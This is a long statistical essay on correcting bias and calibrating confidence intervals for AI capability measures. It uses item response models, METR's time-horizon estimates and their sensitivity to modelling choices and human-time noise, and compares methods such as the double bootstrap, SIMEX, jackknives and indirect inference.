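Educational testers face a similar problem. They estimate the difficulty and slope of each test question from a calibration sample of respondents, then use the results to estimate other people's abilities. In *The Impact of Fallible Item Parameter Estimates on Latent Trait Recovery* (2010), Cheng and Yuan point out that the usual standard error treats the difficulties and slopes as known, and they derive a formula for a larger one.

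Liu and Yang (2018), in *Bootstrap-Calibrated Interval Estimates for Latent Variable Scores in Item Response Theory*, use simulation instead. Their work is the closest tested precedent for calibrating the intervals of a capability index. To score one pattern of right and wrong answers, their procedure has these steps:

1. Estimate the question parameters from N calibration respondents, and compute the posterior distribution of ability for the answer pattern.
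2. Draw a plausible ability from this posterior.
3. Simulate answers from N new respondents, re-estimate the question parameters, and compute the posterior for the same answer pattern again.
4. Record the share of the new posterior that lies below the ability drawn in step 2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. If the question parameters were known exactly, these shares would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Use their actual quantiles to adjust the nominal level of the original interval.

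Calibration reduces the coverage error of an interval with only an upper end from order 1/N to order 1/N². A second round could reduce it to order 1/N³, but would require nested resampling. Liu and Yang considered a second round unnecessary at most nominal levels because one round was accurate with 250 respondents. They suggested a double bootstrap for models with several abilities per person, where computing the posterior directly becomes slow, but didn't test one.

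The simulations used a 36-question test with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. They generated 500 calibration samples with 250 respondents each and another 500 with 500 respondents each, and used 500 bootstrap samples for each calibration. The main measure was how often the interval contained an ability drawn from the true posterior, which is the distribution of ability among people with the same answer pattern.

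The uncalibrated intervals did worst for people two standard deviations above average. With 250 respondents, their coverage missed the nominal level by more than 8 percentage points, and calibration reduced the largest error to 2 points. With 500 respondents, uncalibrated coverage was still more than 2.5 points too low, and calibration brought it within 1 point of the nominal level.

Calibration hardly improved coverage of one person's fixed true ability. Liu and Yang's posterior used a normal prior, which pulls every estimate towards the average. For a person two standard deviations below average, coverage was off by as much as 40 percentage points, with or without calibration. More calibration respondents didn't help, because the problem came from the prior and the length of the test.

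Replacing the normal prior with Jeffreys' prior, which is much weaker, substantially improved coverage of the fixed ability. With that prior, calibration sometimes improved coverage by about 10 points with 250 respondents, but it made almost no difference with 500. Epoch's flat prior on capability should likewise avoid most of the pull towards the average.

*Adaptively Transformed Mixed Model Prediction of General Finite Population Parameters* (2017) has a similar theoretical result for the value of one unit in a model that treats the units as random draws from a population. With n units, the plug-in interval has a coverage error of order 1/n, and calibration by parametric bootstrap reduces the error to a smaller order. The simulations draw a new value for the unit each time, as in Liu and Yang's main measure, so the guarantee doesn't apply to each fixed value separately.

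Liu and Yang also applied their method to a real science test, using 300 respondents for calibration and scoring 300 others. Calibration widened the middle half of the posterior by more than 10% for 86 of the 300 scored respondents with the normal prior, and for 97 with Jeffreys' prior.

### Are there enough AI systems?

Studies of people usually have larger calibration samples than these simulations. Across 889 data sets in *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), the median number of respondents was 909. At that size, uncertainty about the question parameters added only a little to the uncertainty in the reliability of scores. Most collections of AI systems are much smaller.

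*Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits a Bayesian item response model to 70 language models and 8,918 questions from five benchmarks. The item response model gives a credible interval for each language model's ability, and can divide that ability into a general component and an adjustment for each benchmark. To score a new language model, Liao and colleagues keep the question parameters fixed at their estimates. Liu and Yang found that this plug-in method gives intervals that are too narrow when the calibration sample is small. Liao and colleagues also use a normal prior for general ability, so their intervals could have poor coverage for unusually strong or weak language models. They test their ability estimates by predicting held-out scores, which doesn't measure the coverage of the intervals.

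Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) fit capability scores to larger datasets in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. They use 140 language models on the 500 questions of MATH-500, and 2,211 models on each of six benchmarks from a public leaderboard.

| Data | Test-takers | Questions or benchmarks | Results for each question or benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Yang's simulations | 250 or 500 | 36 | 250 or 500 |
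| Liao and colleagues | 70 | 8,918 | up to 70 |
| Qu and colleagues, MATH-500 | 140 | 500 | 140 |
| Qu and colleagues, leaderboard | 2,211 | 541 to 12,032 | up to 2,211 |
| ECI, 2025 | 179 | 38 | about 35 |

The ECI's 35 results per benchmark contain more information than 35 answers to one question, because each result is an average over hundreds of questions rather than a single pass or fail. But 35 results are still few for estimating a benchmark's difficulty and slope, especially if most of them are near 0% or 100%.

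Liu and Yang's error rates suggest that calibration could lose much of its advantage in small collections. Going from 250 respondents to 70 would multiply the error without calibration, which is of order 1/N, by 3.6, and the error with calibration, which is of order 1/N², by 13. The largest errors at 250 respondents were 8 points without calibration and 2 points with it, so they would grow to 29 and 26 points. These aren't forecasts, since the rates hold only when N is large, but they show that calibration could work with 250 respondents and still fail with 70.

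Individual answers are much better than benchmark averages for limiting bias in shared parameters, because each system has hundreds or thousands of answers. In the MATH-500 data, n/m is 0.28 for the 140 language models, compared with 24 for the systems in the ECI. The questions also have their own parameters, and each question has only 140 results, so n/m for the questions is 3.6. One level of simulation would reduce this to an n/m³ of 0.0002, which leaves little for a second level to correct if the answers are independent and the model is right.

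Ho and colleagues used averages because many benchmarks don't publish answers to individual questions. Even when they do, the repeated fits a bootstrap requires can fail. Qu and colleagues report that mirt, the software Liu and Yang used, failed to converge on four of the six leaderboard benchmarks. They attribute the failures to data that leave some parameters poorly determined, for example when nearly every system gives the same result on a question. Their own algorithm converged on all six and ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative.

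## Can it correct an error in the model of outcomes itself?

The double bootstrap can't correct a false assumption in the model of outcomes, because every level simulates from the same family of models. To see what it leaves out, write θ_F for the value that the best-fitting member of the family would give with unlimited data. The error of an estimate then has two parts:

θ̂ − θ = (θ̂ − θ_F) + (θ_F − θ)

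The first part of the error comes from limited data and the fitting procedure. The second part comes from misspecification, meaning that the true process lies outside the fitted family. Simulated data are generated from the fitted family, so the second part is zero in them and both bootstrap levels measure only the first. Collecting more data makes this worse in one respect, because the interval narrows around θ_F instead of θ.

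### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by the time it takes a skilled human. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the system will succeed half the time. For a task of length t, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (log h − log t)))

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve from the 40-task example, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and log h as the crossing point a/b. The same two parameters give the 80% horizon, which is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

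METR's March 2026 analysis used about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The tasks take a human from one second to at most 30 hours, and each system typically attempts each task eight times. METR fits each system separately and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size so that large families don't dominate.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest system at the time, the 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. These horizons imply a β of about 0.6, which puts the fitted chance of success at 98% on a one-minute task and 37% on a 30-hour task. The data therefore stop well before the curve gets close to zero.

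METR computes its intervals with a nonparametric bootstrap that draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to every resample. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of this width comes from the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to its current suite of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take eight hours or more, the estimates for individual systems changed by −57% to +55%.

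METR resamples real outcomes, so the interval doesn't depend on outcomes scattering around the curve as the model assumes. But every refit uses a logistic curve, so the interval is still for θ_F, the horizon of the best-fitting logistic curve.

### A penalty that flattened the curves

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software maximised the wrong quantity. It multiplied the weighted log-likelihood by 10 and subtracted β², a penalty that favoured small slopes and made every curve slightly too flat. Most tasks are shorter than a strong system's horizon, and a flatter curve has to cross 50% at a longer task length to match the system's successes on them. Removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. For weak systems, the penalty had mostly made horizons too short.

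A parametric bootstrap could have exposed this mistake, because the penalty acts again in each refit. Suppose the penalty multiplies a strong system's horizon by 1.25 every time. A true horizon of 12 hours then gives an estimate of 15, and refits to data simulated from that estimate average 18.75. The gap between 15 and 18.75 shows that the fitting procedure inflates horizons, but it doesn't identify the cause. One level of correction gives 2·15 − 18.75 = 11.25 hours. Refits at the second level of simulation average 23.4 hours, and the double correction gives 12.2. On a logarithmic scale the bias is constant, so one level of correction recovers 12 hours exactly.

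METR's own resampling could not have exposed the bias from the penalty, because the resampled data go through the same penalised fit as the real data. The refits scatter around the penalised estimate of 15 hours, and refits from a second round of resampling would scatter around those from the first. The parametric version succeeds only because its simulated data come from a curve whose horizon the evaluator knows.

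Once someone notices a mistake like this, of course, the best remedy is to remove the penalty.

### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. A failure to which the curve assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000 lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. A flatter curve reduces these losses, so the failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

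METR demonstrated the effect by editing Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

A double bootstrap would miss this problem. Data simulated from the fitted logistic curve contain about as many failures on short tasks as the curve predicts, so those failures would not distort a logistic refit. The refits would centre close to 12 hours at both levels of the bootstrap, apart from any ordinary small-sample bias.

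METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. One multiplied the logistic curve by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a small chance of failure. Another gave all systems the same slope, and others replaced the logistic with a thicker-tailed curve or a local average. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR then left out one task family at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The common slope did best, but several others did nearly as well, so the data do not clearly show which shape is right.

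*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined another assumption, that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible increasing curve, shared by all 26 systems, that converts human time into difficulty. The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

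Their two models predicted held-out task families better than a logistic baseline on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where some of the two models' estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, all three models nearly agree. So METR's conclusion that estimates from reasonable modeling choices generally stay inside the intervals holds for the systems people now care about most, but misspecification has already put the estimates for some older systems outside them.

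An evaluator can measure this kind of error by simulating outcomes from the flexible curve and fitting the logistic curve to them. If the flexible curve is correct, the difference between the two curves' horizons is the logistic curve's bias. But an evaluator who trusts the flexible curve that much may as well report its horizon directly.

More flexible models also have drawbacks. METR explains in a note on the limits of time horizons that it fits only two parameters partly because there are too few tasks to support many more. Nguyen and Fithian address this by sharing one curve across all systems. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that the success rate never rises with task length. The fitted curve is a step function. The ordinary bootstrap does not reproduce the distribution of the curve's crossing point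 even in large samples, so the second level of a double bootstrap would be correcting a first level that was already invalid.

### Noise in the human times

The task lengths on the curve's horizontal axis also contain errors. METR usually sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, but for some tasks it has only a researcher's or an expert's estimate. According to METR's analysis, 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 4.

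Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times will be in that group partly because their recorded times are too high. These errors stretch the upper end of the scale and probably raise the 50% horizons of the strongest systems. A parametric bootstrap that keeps the recorded times fixed cannot detect the problem, because it treats those times as exact in every simulated data set.

Simulation can help if it includes the noise. METR used simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, a standard method for data with measurement error:

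1. Estimate the noise. METR took the logarithm of a measured time to have a standard deviation of 0.78/√n, where n is the number of successful human attempts, and used 1.05 for an estimated time.
2. Add further noise to the recorded times, with λ times the variance of the noise already there, and refit the curve. METR did this 200 times for each value of λ.
3. Find how the horizon changes with λ. METR assumed that it grows exponentially.
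4. Extend the trend back to λ = −1, where the added noise would cancel the original noise.

For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The trend behind that figure implies that doubling the noise variance would lengthen the horizon by 57% on average, to about 19 hours.

SIMEX and the bootstrap corrections both increase a known error by known amounts and extrapolate back to zero error, using the same arithmetic. Let f(λ) be the average logarithm of the horizon with added noise λ. A straight line through f(0) and f(1) gives 2f(0) − f(1) at λ = −1, which is the ordinary bootstrap correction. A quadratic through f(0), f(1) and f(2) gives 3f(0) − 3f(1) + f(2) at the same point, which is the double bootstrap correction.

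The extrapolation can depend heavily on the scale. If METR's exponential trend is right, a correction on the logarithmic scale gives 7.6 hours with either one or two levels. Applying the same formulas to hours gives 5.2 hours with one level and 9.0 with two.

METR warns against relying on the exact result. Adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. For the strongest systems, METR can't rule out any true reduction from 0% to 60%. It repeated the correction with other curves and without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. In the table, the uncorrected figures for the last three curves are calculated from METR's percentage changes.

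| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon, uncorrected | Corrected for noise | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 11h 59m | 7h 38m | 5h 20m |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | about 11h 10m | 7h 4m | 5h 9m |
| Logistic with one slope for all systems | about 8h 20m | 7h 51m | 5h 36m |
| Weibull survival curve | about 11h 10m | 6h 49m | 5h 13m |

The correction brings the curves much closer together, so some of the disagreement between them probably came from the noise.

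SIMEX corrects for random errors in the times, but not for errors that all go in one direction. ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how both kinds affect the horizons in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores human attempts that failed, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR thinks people often fail for reasons unrelated to a task's length, so it isn't clear how much of this increase is right. But the increase is about as large as the SIMEX correction and in the opposite direction, and adding bootstrap levels could not show which matters more.

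The growth trend is much less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are. If every human time is too high by the same factor, every horizon is too high by that factor, and the doubling time doesn't change. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. It could change more if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

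### The shifts compared with the interval

The table compares these errors. The last column is for a parametric bootstrap that simulates outcomes from the fitted logistic curve and keeps the tasks and their recorded times fixed.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Would the bootstrap show the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty | down by up to 20% for recent systems | Yes |
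| Use another reasonable curve | down by up to 35% for recent systems | No |
| Correct for random noise in human times | down 36% for Opus 4.6 | Only if it also simulates the noise |
| Cap human times at 8 hours | down 10–15% for recent systems | No |
| Leave out public tasks | down 40% for Opus 4.6 | No, though resampling tasks partly would |
| Count failed human attempts | up 28–47% | No |

Each of the downward shifts would leave Opus 4.6 above 5.3 hours, the lower end of its published interval. Two of the combinations in the previous table fall just below it, at 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes. But those combinations also omit the public tasks, and METR attributes most of the drop from omitting them to five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. The interval already allows for this kind of chance variation between task sets.

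Even a shift that stays inside the interval can considerably reduce its coverage. On a logarithmic scale, the lower end of the interval is 0.82 below the estimate, and the SIMEX correction is 0.45. If 0.82 is 1.96 standard errors, the correction is about 1.1 standard errors. A bias of that size would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 81%.

The bias would matter more with more tasks. If the suite had four times as many families and the estimate stayed at 12 hours, the interval would be roughly half as wide, with its lower end near 8 hours. The SIMEX estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes would then fall outside the interval. As METR says, the choice of tasks in the present suite is a bigger source of uncertainty than any single modelling decision, but that will change if the suite grows and the model stays the same.

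### Tasks of equal length

A parametric bootstrap of METR's model would also produce intervals that are too narrow, even if the curve had the right shape. The curve gives the average chance of success at each task length, and simulating from it gives every task of that length the same chance, but real tasks of similar length differ widely. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

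If every one of those tasks had a 50% chance of success, six independent runs would all have the same outcome on only about 3% of them. In fact, the runs had identical outcomes on about two-thirds. Across all systems and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian find that 83% of sets of runs have identical outcomes, whereas the logistic baseline predicts about 60%.

The effect on the interval follows from the variance formula of Zhou and colleagues, (σ² + w/m)/n. Suppose the tasks with mixed results have a 50% chance of success. The variance of success rates between tasks, σ², is then 1/6, and the average run-to-run variance, w, is 1/12. With six runs per task (m = 6), σ² + w/m is 0.181. A simulation that gives every task a 50% chance has σ² = 0 and w = 1/4, so the sum is 0.042. The simulated interval for the average score would be about half as wide as it should be for new tasks, and a nominal 95% interval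 would have about 65% coverage. The horizon depends on such averages, so its interval would be too narrow by a similar factor. Calibration wouldn't correct this, because the second level again gives every task of the same length the same chance of success.

Nguyen and Fithian's second model could generate realistic data. It has three sources of variation beyond the curve, and an evaluator could simulate from it as follows:

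1. Draw a difficulty adjustment for each task family.
2. Draw another adjustment for each task, and add both to the difficulty that its human time predicts.
3. For each pair of system and task, draw a chance of success from a beta distribution centred on the model's prediction.
4. Draw the individual runs with that chance.

METR's bootstrap preserves the same variation without a model, because it resamples whole families and tasks. Its intervals may be slightly too wide, because resampling families already reproduces the variation between tasks, and resampling tasks and attempts within them counts some of it twice. If every family had three tasks that were no more alike than tasks from different families, the interval for an average score would be about 29% too wide. The excess is small when tasks in a family are very similar.

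A double bootstrap could measure this error. The evaluator would simulate data sets with the four steps above, run METR's three-stage bootstrap on each, and count how often the interval contains the known horizon. With 1,000 data sets and 1,000 resamples of each, this takes about a million logistic fits per system, compared with the roughly 300,000 that METR already runs to reproduce its whole analysis. The calibration would be only as good as the richer model, but it would at least account for the differences between tasks of equal length.

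### The Bayesian reanalysis

Differences between tasks of equal length also affect what an 80% horizon means. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian item response model in which each task's difficulty depends on its human time plus a random amount. This model allows two definitions of the 80% horizon:

- The typical horizon is the length at which the system has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for that length.
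- The marginal horizon is the length at which the system has an 80% chance on a task drawn at random from those of that length.

The marginal horizon is shorter. Suppose that difficulty varies between tasks of the same length with a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. A system with an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty succeeds on only about 70% of tasks overall, because the hard tasks lower its success rate by more than the easy ones raise it. To succeed on 80% overall, it needs a chance of about 90% on the average task. At 50%, the two effects cancel and the definitions agree.

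Moss concluded that METR reports something close to the typical horizon and so overstates capability at 80% success by roughly a factor of ten. METR staff replied that their curve is closer to the marginal definition. They fit it to all tasks of each length, easy and hard, so the spread in difficulty already flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. Moss conceded that the description of METR's method was wrong.

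The estimates still disagree widely. For a system that METR staff took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 for the marginal one. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition, but its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's.

The statistician thinks the two models' results probably differ because the models treat errors in the human times differently. Moss's model combines tasks that people completed with tasks whose times someone estimated. An error in an estimated time then looks like a real difference in difficulty, which lengthens the tail of hard tasks and shortens the marginal horizon. The other model used only tasks with measured times to calculate horizons. With a single recorded time per task, the data cannot show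 whether a difference in times comes from noise or difficulty, and Moss thinks any current estimate of the 80% horizon will depend heavily on prior assumptions. A double bootstrap built on either model would treat that model's split between noise and difficulty as correct.

Moss also tested the trend over time and found that four shapes of growth fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. With a straight-line trend in ability, which means exponential growth in the horizon, the 95% interval for reaching a 50% horizon of 125 years ran from June 2031 to October 2033. With a quadratic trend, it ran from July 2028 to March 2032. Each interval excludes the other's mean forecast. Simulating from the straight line would measure the uncertainty in its slope but would not show that a curve fits about as well.

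### Longer tasks

The curve's assumptions matter more for strong systems, because few tasks are hard enough to show where their success falls off. In an extreme example, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a fitted 50% horizon of 150 minutes on short-answer tasks for a system answering without written reasoning. Adding ten invented benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming the system would fail them all, cut the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. Resampling the original tasks could not have supplied those failures.

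In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its next update came in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. METR staff scored some of the results themselves, including those from evaluations that AI systems had designed.

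Longer tasks should reduce the dependence on the shape of the curve, because they show where a strong system begins to fail. But they are harder to time. In the earlier suite, only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times, according to the statistician who replied to Moss. If the new tasks rely on estimates as heavily, noise in the human times will remain a problem for the strongest systems, and the bootstrap can correct for it only with a good model of that noise.

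## Which other methods correct the same bias?

Several methods can remove bias from a fitted score with one level of simulation or none. The table compares four of them on two earlier examples, the run-to-run variance with five runs per task and the difficulty gap in the two-item Rasch test. The true value is 1 in both examples.

| Method | Corrected variance | Corrected gap | Model fits |
|---|---|---|---|
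| No correction | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Bootstrap, one level | 0.96 | 0 | about 1,000 |
| Double bootstrap | 0.992 | 2 | about 2,000 |
| Bootstrap with ratios | 1 | 1 | about 1,000 |
| Leave-one-run-out jackknife | 1 | not available | 6 |
| Indirect inference | 1 | 1 | a few hundred |
| Conditional likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both examples favour these methods because the fit in each one multiplies the true value by a constant. When the bias is less regular, each method works only under its own conditions.

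### A change of scale

The ordinary bootstrap correction subtracts the bias, which works if the bias is the same at θ̂ as at θ. In the variance example the bias differs between the two, but the ratio of the average estimate to the truth is always 0.8, so the evaluator can divide by that ratio instead. The refits average 0.64, which is 0.8 times the original estimate of 0.8. Dividing the original estimate by the ratio gives 1.

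Dividing amounts to bootstrapping the logarithm of the score. The basic interval on the logarithmic scale, converted back, is

[θ̂² / q(0.975), θ̂² / q(0.025)]

For the typical data set, the basic interval computed on the log scale and converted back runs from 0.87 to 1.15 and has exactly 95% coverage. Calibrating the basic interval on the original scale gives the same interval, but only with an enormous number of draws. Taking logarithms doesn't change the percentile interval, because the quantiles of the logarithms are the logarithms of the quantiles.

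A badly chosen scale makes the correction less accurate. In the autoregression with ten periods and a true coefficient of 0.5, the estimates average 0.315 and the refits 0.145. Subtracting the estimated bias gives 0.485, but dividing by the estimated ratio gives 0.68. An evaluator can choose between the two by simulating from several parameter values and checking whether the difference or the ratio between the average estimate and the true value stays constant. Sometimes neither works. In the labour-force simulations, the bias changed with the true coefficient, and a ratio is meaningless when that coefficient is 0. A second level of bootstrapping is most useful when no simple scale makes the bias constant.

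### BCa intervals

The BCa interval, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1987, uses quantiles of the refits, as the percentile interval does, but shifts them. For an end that would normally use the quantile at level Φ(z), it uses the level

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a·(z₀ + z)) )

Here z₀ measures bias as the normal quantile that corresponds to the share of refits below θ̂. The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error changes with the parameter, and evaluators usually estimate it by leaving out each observation in turn. If both are zero, the result is the percentile interval.

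This works well for small biases. If an estimate is biased upward by a fifth of a standard error, 42% of the refits fall below it, so z₀ is −0.2. With a = 0, a 90% interval then uses the 2% and 89% quantiles instead of the 5% and 95% quantiles. It runs from 1.84 standard errors below the estimate to 1.44 above it, which is the correct interval.

When the bias is large, BCa needs quantiles too far into the tail for the refits to estimate. For a downward bias of half a standard error, the upper end of a 95% interval uses the 99.85% quantile, which 10,000 refits can estimate, but for a bias of one standard error it uses the 99.996% quantile, which is too extreme for that many refits. In the variance example, only about 5 refits in 10,000 exceed the estimate of 0.8, so both ends of the interval would land on the largest refit, near 0.83. Even for ordinary statistics, BCa had worse coverage than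 the double bootstrap in most of Zrimšek and Štrumbelj's small samples, though it takes far less computation.

### Analytical corrections and jackknives

An analytical correction replaces simulation with a formula for the leading term of the bias. For a maximum likelihood estimate of one parameter from N independent observations, the formula is

bias ≈ (½·E[L‴] + E[L′·L″]) / (N·I²)

where L is the log-likelihood of one observation, the primes denote derivatives, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about the parameter. The first term reflects the lopsidedness of the likelihood's peak, and the second reflects how its slope and curvature vary together. The correction needs only one fit, but someone has to derive the formula for each new kind of score. In the variance example, the formula for the bias is −φ/m. Putting in the estimate of 0.8 gives a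 corrected value of 0.96, the same as one level of simulation.

The jackknife estimates the bias by refitting to less data. The leave-one-out version takes

m·θ̂ − (m − 1)·(average estimate with one run left out)

With four runs per task, the variance estimate averages 0.75, so the correction gives 5 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.75 = 1. This assumes that the bias is proportional to 1/m.

For the jackknife to correct this bias, the evaluator must leave out runs rather than tasks. With 99 tasks and five runs each, the estimate still averages 0.8, so a jackknife over tasks would show no bias. Resampling whole tasks has the same weakness. *Estimation and inference for linear panel data models under misspecification* (2014) proves that in linear models, the distribution from resampling whole units does not contain the incidental-parameter bias. A second level of the same resampling would not reveal it either.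 But resampling tasks does reproduce the spread of the estimates, so an evaluator can correct the interval's centre by leaving out runs and set its width by resampling tasks.

*Efficient Bias Correction for Cross-section and Panel Data* (Hahn, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) proves that the choice between bootstrap, leave-one-out and analytical corrections barely affects precision if the original estimate θ̂ is efficient, meaning that it has the smallest possible variance in large samples. The three corrected estimates then have the same variance even in a more accurate approximation. This is because the difference between two estimates of the bias is an estimate of zero. If that difference were correlated with θ̂, adding a multiple of it to θ̂ would reduce the variance, which is impossible for an efficient estimate.

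The result does not cover the split-sample jackknife, which subtracts the average of two half-sample estimates from 2θ̂. It needs only three fits and, unlike the leave-one-out version, can handle runs that depend on earlier ones. However, its estimate of the bias is much noisier. In the variance example with four runs per task, its corrected estimate has a variance 12.5% larger than that of the leave-one-out version.

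The gap can be far wider in nonlinear models. Hahn and colleagues simulated the labour-force participation of 500 women with a probit model, which resembles a logistic model. In *Indirect Inference for Nonlinear Panel Models with Fixed Effects*, Chen (2022) ran similar simulations based on 664 women. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for the effect of having children under three. For Hahn and colleagues, coverage is 100% minus the rate of false rejections.

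| Correction | Hahn and colleagues, 4 years | Hahn and colleagues, 8 years | Chen, 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 64% | 79% |
| Analytical | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Leave-one-out jackknife | 86% | 96% | 95% |
| Split-sample jackknife | 47% | 75% | 96% |
| Indirect inference | – | – | 93–94% |

With four years of data, the split-sample method had a 38% bias in the opposite direction from the original 42% bias, and its standard deviation was twice the original. It probably did better in Chen's simulations because Chen used a separate, larger standard error for it. Neither study included a double bootstrap, but one would have little room to improve on the analytical results.

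Correcting a bias can make the estimate less accurate. Hahn and colleagues estimated a treatment effect from 1,000 observations with 20 terms in a preliminary regression. The bootstrap and both jackknives cut the bias from 1.95 to between 0.4 and 0.7, but they raised the root mean square error from 4.7 to between 5.2 and 5.6. An evaluator who only wants a point estimate might reasonably leave such a bias uncorrected, but a confidence interval around that estimate would still be off centre.

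### Intervals from a few subsamples

Most jackknives correct only the estimate. Higgins (2026), in *Jackknife Inference for Fixed Effects Models*, builds an interval from the same half-sample estimates, θ̂₁ and θ̂₂:

2θ̂ − ½(θ̂₁ + θ̂₂) ± t · ½|θ̂₁ − θ̂₂|

The estimates from the two halves of the sample have the same bias, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving only noise. A single difference gives a very rough measure of that noise, so the 95% interval uses a t multiplier of 12.7 instead of 1.96. Adding more subsamples lowers the multiplier.

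Higgins tested the method on a linear model with 100 units, ten periods and a true coefficient of 0.5. Uncorrected intervals had 41% coverage. The interval above had 95% coverage, but its average length was 2.1, too long to be useful. Adding estimates from five groups of units reduced the average length to 0.42 and coverage to 93%. Coverage ranged from 40% to 90% for an analytical correction and from 71% to 99% for a block bootstrap, depending on a setting that the researcher must choose.

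Subsamples can also provide the second-level correction. If M₁ is the average estimate from the two halves of the runs and M₂ is the average from the three thirds, then 3θ̂ − 3M₁ + M₂ removes bias terms of order 1/m and 1/m² with six fits. The double bootstrap uses the same formula, but with simulated samples instead of smaller ones.

When both systems and tasks have their own parameters, each set adds a bias. *probitfe and logitfe* (2016) provides corrections for such logistic and probit models. Higgins's version of the jackknife splits the data in half along each dimension separately, then subtracts half the sum of the four half-sample estimates from three times the full-sample estimate. It also worked in a probit model that multiplies unit and period parameters together, with 95% to 96% coverage for 100 units and ten periods when the covariate was independent of past outcomes.

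Capability indices often have too few scores for this method. Halving the benchmarks would leave some systems in the Epoch Capabilities Index with only two scores, and the bias in such small samples may not follow the 1/m pattern.

### Indirect inference

An ordinary bootstrap simulates from the estimate and measures how far the refits fall from it. Indirect inference searches for the parameter value whose refits average out at the estimate. Chen's version for models with unit parameters has four steps:

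1. Fit the model to the real data, which gives θ̂ and an estimate of each unit's parameter.
2. Draw H sets of random numbers and keep them for the whole search.
3. For a candidate value of θ, simulate H data sets from these random numbers and the estimated unit parameters. Refit the model to each and average the estimates.
4. Change the candidate until the average equals θ̂.

In the variance example, refits average 0.8 times the candidate, so a candidate of 1 gives refits that average 0.8, which matches the estimate. In the two-item test, refits double the candidate gap, so a candidate of 1 gives a gap of 2, which also matches the estimate. The double bootstrap fails in the two-item test because it extrapolates from points at and above the estimate, while the search moves to the right value.

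The advantage is small when the bias is moderate. In the labour-force simulations, an estimate of 1.0 corresponds to a true coefficient of 1.5, and a double correction would raise the estimate to about 1.48, according to the earlier projection.

The method works only if different parameter values give different average estimates. Simulating H data sets for each candidate parameter value multiplies the variance of the result by 1 + 1/H, so ten data sets increase the standard error by about 5%. With pass/fail data, simulated outcomes jump between pass and fail as the candidate changes, so the search can't rely on derivatives. Keeping the unit parameters at their noisy estimates can also leave some bias. For the effect of children aged 6 to 17, Chen's method with ten data sets changed the bias from 14% to −18%, although both were small compared with the standard deviation of nearly 40%.

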